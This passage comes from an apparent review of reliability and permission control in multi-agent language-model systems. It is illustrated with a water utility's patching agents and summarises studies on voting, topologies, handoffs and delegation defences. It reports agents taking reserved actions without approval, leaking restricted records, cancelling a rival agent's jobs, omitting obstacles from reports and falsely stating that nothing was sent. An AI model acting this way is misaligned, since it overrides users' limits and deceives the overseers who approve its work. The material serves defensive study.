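where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from *n*. With five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, this gives 0.12%. Five cheap agents would therefore outperform one expensive agent that is wrong 1% of the time.

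The formula requires errors to be independent, which Patel and colleagues justify by the random variation between runs. They also assume that when agents err, they rarely settle on the same wrong answer. They state that the chance of a match is at most 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of possible answers. For a tester that only approves or rejects, *m* is 2 and the limit is 1, which every probability satisfies.

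The paper describes trials on invoices, support tickets and contracts, and reports that about 11% of actions needed extra agents. It does not give the number of actions, and its appendix derives the rate of 3.4 errors per million actions from the formula rather than from a count of errors. However, the formula gives about 1 per million for 13 agents, and 3.4 is the target. Demonstrating the target by testing would take about 880,000 independent actions without an error.

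Their own correlation figures undermine the result. They report an error correlation of 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 when they varied the temperature, and 0.08 between different model families. For a correlation ρ, they give the error rate as at most (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*, which has the same form as the beta-factor model. With ρ = 0.08 and *p* = 0.05, this bound is about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. An algebra mistake leads them to conclude that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Solving their formula correctly gives a limit of about 0.00005 for 13 agents, and 11 agents miss the target even with no correlation. The extra agents don't solve this problem either, because five agents that agree on a wrong answer don't trigger another round.

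Voting helps with random errors. In one example from Patel and colleagues, a single agent added up a column of an invoice incorrectly and the others outvoted it. Voting over repeated runs can also help a single agent that fails unpredictably, provided it is right more than half the time on that task, but not one that fails the task every time. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

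A vote can also protect an organisation that doesn't know which model is best. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official web pages and list the hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. On the chemicals with several hazards, the best model never failed in 70 runs, the middle one failed 7 times in 69 and the weakest 30 times in 70. The majority vote failed once. It did much better than the weakest model, but the sample is too small to rank it firmly against the best one. The best single agent is therefore the fair comparison for a redundant system.

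The one failure came from the voting procedure. A server error removed one model's answer, so the procedure required both remaining models to agree, and one of them had left out a hazard. If the combining step fails with probability *v* and too many agents fail with probability Φ, the system fails with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)Φ. Adding agents cannot reduce this below *v*. By their calculation, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model at *v* = 5%.

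Disagreement between checkers is useful even without a vote. If the utility's checkers split two to one, the patch can go to the engineer with each side's reasons attached. This works only if the checkers give their verdicts before the actuator acts.

### Forms of diversity and their cost

Giving the same model several prompts is the easiest way to add diversity, but the programming tests suggest it helps very little. Using a different model helps more, but that model may also perform worse. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the replacement from the same company failed on 51% of its tasks, compared with 37% for the agent it replaced. The utility should compare candidates by how many bad patches get past the whole group rather than by how different their answers look.

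Giving agents different data can matter as much as giving them different models. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that copies of the last agent can't correct an error they all receive from an earlier step. If the reader passes on a superseded notice, three excellent testers may all approve the wrong patch. One tester could instead fetch the notice directly from the software maker. Even then, all three may depend on the same ambiguous specification, and ambiguous specifications were one source of shared failures in the missile program.

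Checks that use different tools and methods are probably the most independent, because they share fewer causes of failure. An ordinary program can compare the patch's digital fingerprint with the one the maker published, and a test on a copy of the server can show whether its programs still run. Neither relies on a language model's judgement, but each covers only part of the problem. For example, the fingerprint confirms that the file is the one the maker published, but a bad patch from the maker would still match. Monitoring models and human approval add further checks, which have their own weaknesses.

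All of this takes money and time. Patel and colleagues report that five parallel runs took 47% longer than one, because the system had to wait for the slowest. They also claim that using cheap models saves 80%, but their comparison is with an expensive model. If the utility's agents already ran on cheap models, it would pay more. Each additional supplier also adds an account to secure and a model to retest after each update.

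The utility can find out whether its checkers miss the same bad patches by giving them all the same set and counting how many get past every one. Bhardwaj and colleagues used joint results to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the chance that four agents would all succeed, without assuming that the agents fail independently. The minimum was 25% based on the results of single agents and pairs. Adding the results of groups of three raised it to 41%, closer to the observed rate of 53%.

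To support the claim that fewer than one in a thousand bad patches get past all three checkers, the utility would need to test about 3,000 bad patches and have none get through. It is unlikely to have that many real examples. It could plant faults in copies of good patches, but planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

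## How the arrangement of agents affects errors

The water utility divides its patching among several agents, but it could give the whole job to one agent, or let the agents message each other instead of reporting to an orchestrator. The choice affects which mistakes occur and whether anyone can notice them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al.) compares a single agent with the four topologies introduced earlier: independent workers, a hierarchy, a peer network and a hybrid.

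### Five arrangements on the same budget

The comparison covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. It tested nine models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, on four of the six benchmarks, and eight on the other two because Anthropic had retired the ninth. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and token budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. The agents in a team therefore had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

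| Work | Single agent's success | Change with independent workers | Change with a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative to the single agent. In financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% (+80.8%), and in planning it fell from 56.8% to 17.0% (−70.0%). The peer network did best at web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and topologies, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents (−0.3%).

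### Why financial analysis gained and planning lost

Kim and colleagues looked for the reasons in the traces, the step-by-step records of each run. In the planning test, agents make objects in the video game Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. In the hierarchy, one agent was responsible for the recipe, another for the inventory and a third for the crafting. Looking up the recipe took one request, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

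The extra messages also used up the token budget. Across all the benchmarks, hierarchies averaged 27.7 turns per task and single agents averaged 7.2. Dividing the 4,800-token budget by those averages gives about 170 tokens per turn for the hierarchy and 670 for the single agent. This leaves the hierarchy little room to keep track of a task in which each step depends on the one before. An owner who paid for more tokens might see a smaller loss.

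In financial analysis, a single agent searched for news of a merger, then for company filings, but its search was too narrow. In the hierarchy, one agent researched the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. None of the three had to wait for another's result.

The utility has both parallel and sequential work. Several agents could check different software makers' notices at the same time. Preparing, testing and installing a patch must happen in order, so using several agents there needs another justification, such as keeping administrator rights away from an agent that reads outside documents.

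### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues also report "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for hierarchies. The first factor cannot mean that independent workers failed 17.2 times as many tasks as single agents, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%.

The two factors are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. Kim and colleagues also report a separate factor, a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, of about 1.1 to 1.3. Using their overall averages, this factor is 1.18 for independent workers, which failed on 63.0% of tasks, and 1.01 for hierarchies.

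The larger factors are hard to interpret even as estimates of extra work. Independent workers have the highest factor, although they exchange no messages and had no coordination failures in the error counts. The factor also had no significant effect on success after controlling for the other measures (p = 0.658).

The counts of particular errors are more useful. The rate at which agents failed to use a fact that they or another agent had already established was 16% to 25% for single agents, 24% for independent workers and 8% in hierarchies, where the orchestrator combined the findings. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, were much more common in hybrids (12.4%) than in hierarchies (1.8%). Letting the utility's writer and tester message each other directly may therefore add a source of error.

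In the independent-worker design, the final step joined the workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the results are not evidence against majority voting.

### How far the results apply

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's capability, the task and the arrangement. It explains about 37% of the variation among combinations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). An equation with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains about 36% (R² = 0.360), so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The software repair and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so the result for each combination has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

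The study's main practical rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs in software repair and command-line work. However, its statistical support is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The term for this effect in their equation is no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The term that remains significant shows only that teams do better where single agents do better.

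Few organisations would give security-critical work to an agent that fails more than half the time. If the rule holds, they should therefore not expect more agents on the same budget to raise the success rate.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues checked their equation on three newer ones, using only the web research test. The best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. This fits the rule, because the strongest single agent gained least. But the equation predicted that the hybrid would be the best arrangement for each model, and it was wrong each time. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid did worse than a single agent.

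The study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. A separate result in programming is consistent with this finding. In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

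### What a summary can lose

An agent passes on a message rather than everything it has read, so each handoff leaves out some information. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that a team of agents cannot do better than one ideal decision-maker who sees all the team's sources.

The proof is short. Let *s* stand for everything that reaches the team from outside, such as documents, search results and test results. Let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the average loss from taking action *a* when the sources are *s*. The agents may exchange any messages and make any random choices, but they learn about the world only through *s*. The probability that they end up choosing action *a* is therefore some number *P*(*a* | *s*) that depends only on *s*. Their average loss is:

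Σ *P*(*a* | *s*) *L*(*a*, *s*) ≥ the smallest value of *L*(*a*, *s*)

The left side is a weighted average of the losses from the different actions, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. The ideal decision-maker always picks the action with the smallest loss. Since this is true for every *s*, it is also true on average.

The same reasoning applies when the person or agent who decides sees only a summary. Suppose the utility loses 10 units by installing a harmful patch and 1 by delaying a good one. Half the patches have a 1% chance of being harmful. The other half, for servers with an old driver, have a 40% chance. An engineer who reads the full notices installs the first kind, with an average loss of 0.1, and delays the second, with an average loss of 0.6, for an overall average of 0.35. If the reader agent's summary leaves out the driver, every patch looks 20.5% likely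 to be harmful. The engineer's best policy is then to delay them all, which raises the average loss to 0.795. A later agent that sees only this summary cannot do better, however long it reasons.

Ao and colleagues tested chains of agents on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. When agents passed their work along a chain, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is slightly worse than guessing. A three-agent chain that passed on probabilities for the answers reached 75.2%, so the format of the message mattered a great deal. A drop this steep probably reflects an unusually poor relay, and most orchestrated systems should lose less accuracy.

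### When dividing the work still pays

The decision-maker in the proof reads everything and draws the best possible conclusion. A real model can read only a limited amount of text, may overlook details in a long history, and doesn't always draw the best conclusion. Several agents that each read part of the material can therefore do better than one agent that reads all of it badly, provided their summaries keep the important details. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares a team with an ideal decision-maker, not with another real agent.

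A team also gains when a member brings in new evidence. An agent that runs a test adds to *s*, but one that rereads the same summary does not. On questions about an invented set of facts, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%. But the evidence has to be relevant. Giving the model Wikipedia for the ordinary questions lowered its accuracy from 90.7% to 87.2%.

In a small experiment, Ao and colleagues had a planner assign resources to tasks in eight cases, and five of its plans were correct. A reviewer that saw only the planner's reports also got five right. A reviewer that could open the original records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 extra records. This is another reason to let the utility's tester fetch the software maker's notice itself.

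Parallel search also helps because three agents can find more sources than one before a deadline, which gives the team more information to start with. This probably explains much of the gain in financial analysis. Ao and colleagues warn that researchers often credit such gains to better coordination when the team just had more information. A fair test of the arrangement would give the single agent and the team the same evidence.

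### What goes wrong in handoffs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of real multi-agent programs into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST now draws on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (software kits for building such systems). It has 14 types of failure in three categories.

| Category | Typical failures | Example at the utility |
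|---|---|---|
| System design | Agents disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, or lose the history of the conversation | The writer installs its own patch |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents don't ask for clarification, withhold information, or ignore what another agent told them | The tester sees a program crash and doesn't tell the orchestrator |
| Verification | Agents stop too early, or check the result badly | The tester confirms that the patch installs, but not that the server's programs still run |

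Annotators who applied the list agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A language model then labelled the full set of traces, so the counts also depend on the model's labelling.

The mix of failures depends on the system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same list to analyse runs in which agents proceeded without asking for clarification in 6.8% of cases and approved a bad result in 9.1%, but withheld information in only 0.8%. The utility therefore has reason to label its own traces before deciding what to fix.

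MAST also assumes that the agents work in one shared system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents with separate owners and private information, and finds that some types of failure don't arise in that setting and others change their meaning. For example, a software supplier's agent that does not disclose an unfixed security flaw may be failing the utility while serving its owner.

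Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not remove all these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. The evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better under every arrangement, and some failures on the list, such as disobeying the task, look like weaknesses of the individual model. But a better model can't use information that another agent never sent. Handoffs can also leave out limits on what the next agent may do, such as the restriction to office servers.

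### When a group settles on the wrong answer

Agents that debate can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also persuade each other to abandon a right answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents debate 7,300 tasks over several rounds, in subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. They studied the errors in 3,211 debates that went past the first round and ended with a wrong answer. They used language models to help sort these errors into six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates without seeing the categories, and 98.1% of the errors they noted fitted one of them.

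Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of the failed debates and had problems with consensus in 83.4%. For comparison, Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended correctly.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
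| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Agents in both groups reasoned badly equally often, but the groups differed in whether the agents corrected their mistakes. This difference is partly true by definition, since agents who end a debate with the right answer must have corrected any earlier wrong one. The figures for agreeing too early are more informative, because agents can agree too early and still be right.

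The majority answer at the start of a debate strongly influences the final answer. When most agents began with the right answer, the group kept it about 91% of the time. When most began with a wrong one, the group corrected it only 34% of the time, though this rose to about 61% on medical questions.

Much of the damage seems to happen in the second round, because that is when the agents first see each other's answers. The utility could have its checkers record their verdicts and reasons before seeing anyone else's. If they disagree, someone should look at the evidence for the minority view before the group decides.

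Changing the team's size or structure did little to reduce failures. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference to the failure rate. Reasoning errors became rarer, but the group overrode correct minorities more often. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, and a hierarchy made answers swing back and forth less but did not reduce failures overall. By contrast, access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. One would expect this from Ao and colleagues' argument.

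Most of the debating agents ran on fairly small open models, and the debates involved little work with files or other software, so the rates may not apply to the utility's agents. The pattern also appears in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In one forecast, agents that criticised each other's work abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

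### Faults planted in a chain

Traces show which failures happen, but it is hard to tell from them whether a particular fault caused the wrong result. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore planted faults in a chain of calculations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through, using each stage's result in the next. They introduced five types of fault through the prompts, ran each type 30 times, and counted how often the final answer was still right. They then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan application passing through four departments.

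| Planted fault | Right answer, arithmetic | Right answer, loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains a false value | 0% | 0% |
| Two subagents' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed visibly, the model usually did the calculation itself. It never recovered from a false value that looked normal, and retrying only repeated the error. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both recovered from every tool failure, but neither recovered from a false value or premature action.

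One hidden fault led to wrong results in more of the later stages when the chain was longer, on average 0.9 stages in a chain of three and 4.7 in a chain of seven. The test's design partly explains this, since each stage calculates with the number it receives. At the utility, a wrong version number from the reader would likewise reach the writer, the tester and the actuator unless one of them looked it up again.

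Chen and colleagues also told the model to detect and correct the fault. It recovered from 67% of the hidden faults when it had the correct earlier value, but from only 8% when it didn't, which was no better than without the instruction. Telling an agent to check for errors therefore does little good if it has no reliable information to check against.

Orchestrators can introduce errors by sending a task to the wrong place. In a test of 26 cases, a program that routed tasks by keywords and labels was right whenever the labels matched the task, but wrong in all ten cases where they were missing or misleading. A language model that read the task description got all 26 right. A simple text-matching program got the ten hard cases right but missed a few of the easy ones. The utility could therefore keep an ordinary program as its orchestrator, as long as the program reads the task description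 and doesn't rely on the label alone.

Dividing a job can also make it easier to inspect. On 20 three-step sums, the model got the right answer whether or not it split the work, but it reported every intermediate result when it split the work and only 37% of them when it didn't. An engineer could use those results to look for the source of an error.

The main weakness of the experiments is that one model performed every stage of the chain, so they show more about how a model treats bad input than about how separate agents behave together. The calculations were also much simpler than real work.

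### Obstacles that agents leave out

Visible failures are the easiest to recover from, but only if the agent that sees one tells the others. More capable agents aren't necessarily more forthcoming. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models that were instructed to help their teammates and could do so without any loss to themselves. A model's capability did not predict how much it cooperated.

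Failing to report an obstacle is especially harmful in a hierarchy, because the orchestrator may know only what its subagents report. Suppose the utility's tester can't open the configuration file for one server. It tests the patch on the other servers and reports only that all tests passed. The orchestrator passes this report to the engineer, who approves installing the patch on a server where it was never tested.

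The utility can require every report to list what the agent could not do as well as what it did, but it shouldn't rely on the agent to fill in that list honestly or completely. The software that runs the agent already records each tool call and its result, including the failed attempt to open the file. An ordinary program can copy the failures from that record into the engineer's approval request, even if the agent's summary omits them.

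## How permissions are lost when agents delegate

An engineer at the water utility tells the orchestrator to prepare a patch for the office servers but to install nothing until the engineer approves. This instruction combines a task with a limit. Someone will probably notice the missing work if a handoff leaves out part of the task. But if the handoff leaves out the limit, the agents can finish the whole job and report success, and the first sign of trouble may be an unapproved patch running on the servers.

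### Permission and authorization

The actuator's administrator rights let it install a patch at any time, whether or not the engineer has authorized it. Kanchi (2026) points out in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that access controls enforce only what the software permits. Organizations mostly rely on review and custom to keep agents within the narrower work assigned to them, and an agent may know its assignment only from the messages it receives.

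Two handoffs are enough to lose the engineer's condition. Suppose the utility puts a supervising agent between the orchestrator and the actuator. The orchestrator asks the supervisor to "prepare the patch for the office servers and have it ready for the engineer's review". This sounds like the original instruction, but it no longer forbids installation. Once the patch is ready, the supervisor asks the actuator to "complete the patching of the office servers", which leaves out the review too. The actuator has the rights to carry out the task and has been given no condition, so it installs the patch.

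*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a simulated clinic. A school had requested a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review it before anything was sent. The lead agent passed this condition on correctly to two supervisors, but one of them sent its two workers empty messages. One worker inferred that the task was to provide the record to the school, and both workers sent it. The other supervisor's branch stopped after drafting and asked the user. The lead agent then incorrectly reported that nothing had gone to the school.

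### Narrowing authority at each handoff

When one agent delegates to another, least privilege means the receiver gets only the authority its part of the job needs, and it must never get more than the sender had. If *A*₀ is what the user authorized, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are what the next two agents may do, then *A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂. Xu and colleagues add that neither finished preparation nor agreement among the agents counts as the user's approval.

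Kanchi argues that no organisation can narrow account rights to fit every task, because permissions are tied to roles and change slowly, while assignments can change every hour. A subagent that inherits only its parent's restrictions has no more permissions than its parent, but it may still have far more than its task requires.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording every delegation and giving it an expiry time. They also warn that if a system checks an agent's rights only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale permission. The utility could follow this advice by giving the actuator rights to the listed servers for one hour after the engineer approves. Outside that hour, a forgotten condition would do no harm because the installation would fail.

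An agent's behavior also depends on which actions it is shown. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents prepared separate software releases on shared machines, and each had a tool that could cancel the other's jobs. When the list of suggested actions included none that affected the other agent's jobs, no agent interfered with them in any of the 52 runs per condition. When the list included such an action and stated its benefit, and the agents' rewards depended on beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across this and a second simulation, though they usually cited harm or fairness rather than the limits of their assignment. Hiding the install action until approval may help the utility, but it is a weaker safeguard than removing the right to install.

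### Nine arrangements and 600 office tasks

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work. They wrote 600 harmless office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks for some preparation and reserves at least three actions for later approval, such as making a payment or sending a letter. The agents have tools for both the preparation and the reserved actions, so an agent that drafts a referral letter could also fax it. There are no attackers or planted instructions. Ordinary software, not a language model, counts a violation whenever a reserved action takes effect.

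The comparison covers nine arrangements: a single agent, four peer networks and four hierarchies. Five model set-ups used one model throughout, and a sixth combined a strong lead model with cheaper worker models. Xu and colleagues also tested two defences on the eight multi-agent arrangements, and they report 90,000 runs in total. The true total seems to be somewhat lower, because the token counts for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, match 200 tasks per arrangement instead of 600.

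These are the averages for the five single-model set-ups without a defence:

| Arrangement | Agents | Tool calls per task | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 6 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer network | 2 | 10 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 4 | 10 | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 8 | 10 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 3 | 15 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
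| Hierarchy, two levels | 7 | 33 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 15 | 69 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The other two arrangements gave the agents specialised roles, which made little difference. Overall, hierarchies completed 97.1% of tasks and took unauthorized actions in 11.7%, while peer networks completed 86.1% and took unauthorized actions in 0.7%. A single agent took unauthorized actions in at most 1% of tasks with every model. Adding the third level of supervisors raised the completion rate by only 0.4 percentage points but raised the rate of unauthorized actions by 8.1 points.

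Deeper hierarchies also had more agents, handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth. The number of agents alone doesn't explain the result, since a network of eight peers did no worse than a network of two. The number of tool calls explains part of it. Unauthorized calls made up about 0.5% of all tool calls in one-level hierarchies and about 1.1% in both two-level and three-level ones, so the third level seems to have added violations mainly by adding calls. But the share in peer networks was only about 0.1%, so hierarchies also had more violations per call.

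The prompts also differed. The single agent's prompt made it responsible for "staying within what the user asked for". The prompt for workers in a hierarchy told them to complete their part from start to finish and to use all relevant tools, but the supervisors' prompt told them to include the user's authorization boundary in every handoff. Some of the gap may come from this wording rather than the hierarchy.

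### Lost limits and ignored limits

A judge model read the messages and assessed whether each limit had reached the agents that acted. It traced 88% of the losses it found to the first handoff, so the lead agent's restatement of the task is the most important message to check.

A lost limit doesn't always lead to a violation. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the limit became weaker or disappeared in about 45% of multi-agent runs, but its hierarchies took unauthorized actions in only 1.0% of tasks. Sol usually avoided these actions even without the instruction. When Sol led workers running on GPT-5.4 Nano, a cheaper model, hierarchies took unauthorized actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 9.4% when every agent ran on Nano. The mixed hierarchies therefore did worse than those using either model throughout. Many companies may choose this combination to save money, and testing the two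 models separately would not reveal the problem.

Agents also violate limits that reach them intact. In the three-level hierarchy of Nano agents, 15.3% of tasks had an unauthorized action, but the judge found a weakened or missing limit in only 2.7%. So the judge considered the limit intact in at least four-fifths of the tasks with a violation. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses that people had identified in a validation sample, but that is too few to explain the difference. Clearer handoffs would probably prevent some violations, but agents also need a check that doesn't depend on their following the message.

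### Why hierarchies can contain errors and still lose permissions

Kim and colleagues found that agents in a hierarchy overlooked established facts less often than single agents did. Their finding seems to conflict with these results because the two studies measured different things. An orchestrator can compare the results it receives from the agents below it and discard a wrong one before it reaches the user. But when supervisors pass limits down the hierarchy, each one can leave them out.

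An unauthorized action also takes effect as soon as a worker makes the tool call, before the orchestrator receives any report. The utility's orchestrator can reject a bad test result, but it can't undo an installation by leaving it out of the summary. In the clinic, the lead agent gave the user a false answer even though it had combined its subagents' reports.

The completion rates are not directly comparable either, because Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same token budget, whereas in the office tasks a three-level hierarchy used about 194,000 tokens per task, 17 times as many as a single agent. The extra computing may explain at least part of the hierarchy's higher completion rate.

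### Checking against the original request

Xu and colleagues tested two defences that keep the user's limits in different places. In both, a separate model first reads the original request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule states the tool's scope (what it may act on) and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never.

In the first defence, this policy stays outside the agents' messages, and software checks every tool call against it. The check gives each call two scores from 0 to 2:

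- The scope score ρ is 0 if the call fits the scope, 1 if the fit is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit.
- The stage score ζ is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never".

The software acts on the higher score, max(ρ, ζ). It allows the call at 0, asks the user at 1 and refuses at 2. At the utility, installing the patch on a listed office server would score ρ = 0 and ζ = 1, so the software would ask the engineer, whatever the supervisor had told the actuator. Installing it on a pump controller would score ρ = 2, so the software would refuse.

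The second defence passes the policy down the chain. At each handoff, a model proposes a narrower version for the next agent, and ordinary code rejects any change that would widen it. This follows the rule about delegation exactly, but it did far more damage to the work:

| Models | Unauthorized, no defence | Unauthorized, original request | Unauthorized, policy in chain | Completion change, original request | Completion change, policy in chain |
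|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

On average, checking against the original request lowered completion by 1.6 percentage points, and passing the policy down the chain lowered it by about 16. The passed-down policy stopped nearly all unauthorized actions, but with some models it also blocked more than half of the calls the task required. The model that narrowed the policy was given the next subtask but not the user's request, and it couldn't predict what later agents would need. The rule against widening authority doesn't prevent excessive narrowing, because a chain that removes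 every permission would also obey it.

The first defence works better than the table suggests. The simulation had no real user, so it automatically approved every call that the software referred for confirmation, including most of the remaining unauthorized actions. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had refused every request, the rate was at most 0.1% for every set-up. Completion fell by at most a further 1.1 points, except with Sol, where it fell by 5.8. The protection depends on how carefully the user answers.

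Checking against the original request also used fewer extra tokens (7% to 19%, compared with 16% to 42%). Its main weakness is that a model that misreads the request at the first step will apply the same wrong rule to every later call. The utility has few enough tools that an engineer could write the rules by hand.

### Approvals that nobody gave

A check that waits for approval needs a reliable record of whether anyone approved. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in several simulated company workflows. In one, a customer's discount request passed through six roles. A finance manager had said they personally leaned towards granting it, but the request had never reached the committee with the power to approve it.

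In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The first summary had usually already left out the manager's uncertainty. The decision itself most often changed first in the customer database, where none of the status field's four options described the situation. When the database and the summary disagreed, the agent that merged them chose the version closer to an approval in 41 of 50 cases.

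The engineer's remark that a patch "looks fine" could turn into an approval in the same way. The actuator's software should therefore look for approval in a record that only the engineer can write to, and ignore what other agents report about it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program or agent with privileges that acts for someone who lacks them. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and sends requests that lead the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker couldn't have done either directly, and the logs record only the trusted agent's actions.

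The same thing can happen without an attacker. In another workflow that Ma and colleagues built, an employee asks an assistant a legitimate planning question. The assistant can't open the relevant record, so it asks a specialist agent in finance, HR or security, which can read all of it. In one run, the employee asked about a project's budget. The finance agent returned four fields the employee had no right to see, including a supplier's sealed bid, and the assistant passed them on.

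A judge model found restricted information in 70 of 90 final answers. An exact search for marker codes planted in the data found it in only 32, because the agents often paraphrased. An organisation that scans outgoing text for exact matches would therefore have missed more than half the leaks. The assistant relayed 70 of the specialists' 73 disclosures. The specialists never revealed a colleague's pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21 of 30 HR runs.

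The specialists could have asked who wanted the information and what that person was allowed to see. They asked questions in only six runs, always after reading the record, and only about business details such as the fiscal year. Ma and colleagues had deliberately made the set-up weak. The handoff didn't include the employee's permissions, the specialist's instructions favoured trust and complete answers, and the software placed no limits on individual fields. The 78% leak rate shows that these models rarely made up for the missing protection, but it isn't an estimate for well-protected systems.

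Checking each tool call separately could miss this leak, because the specialist is allowed to read the record and the assistant is allowed to answer the employee. The handoff has to include the access limits of the person who asked. In the repaired version, trusted software supplied the employee's identity and the list of fields that employee could see, and it rejected any handoff without them. No restricted information leaked in 20 new runs, but this was a small test with one model, and the result is compatible with a leak rate of up to 16%. The measure of usefulness was also lenient, because an answer counted as useful if it contained a relevant keyword.

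### Permitted actions that break a shared limit

Some limits apply to the agents' combined actions. In a third workflow, five customer-service agents dealt in turn with the same customer. Each could pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but the company handbook capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter. No software enforced the cap, and the simulated customer asked for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. In 47 of 60 runs, the payments totaled more than $40, although each was within the $20 limit.

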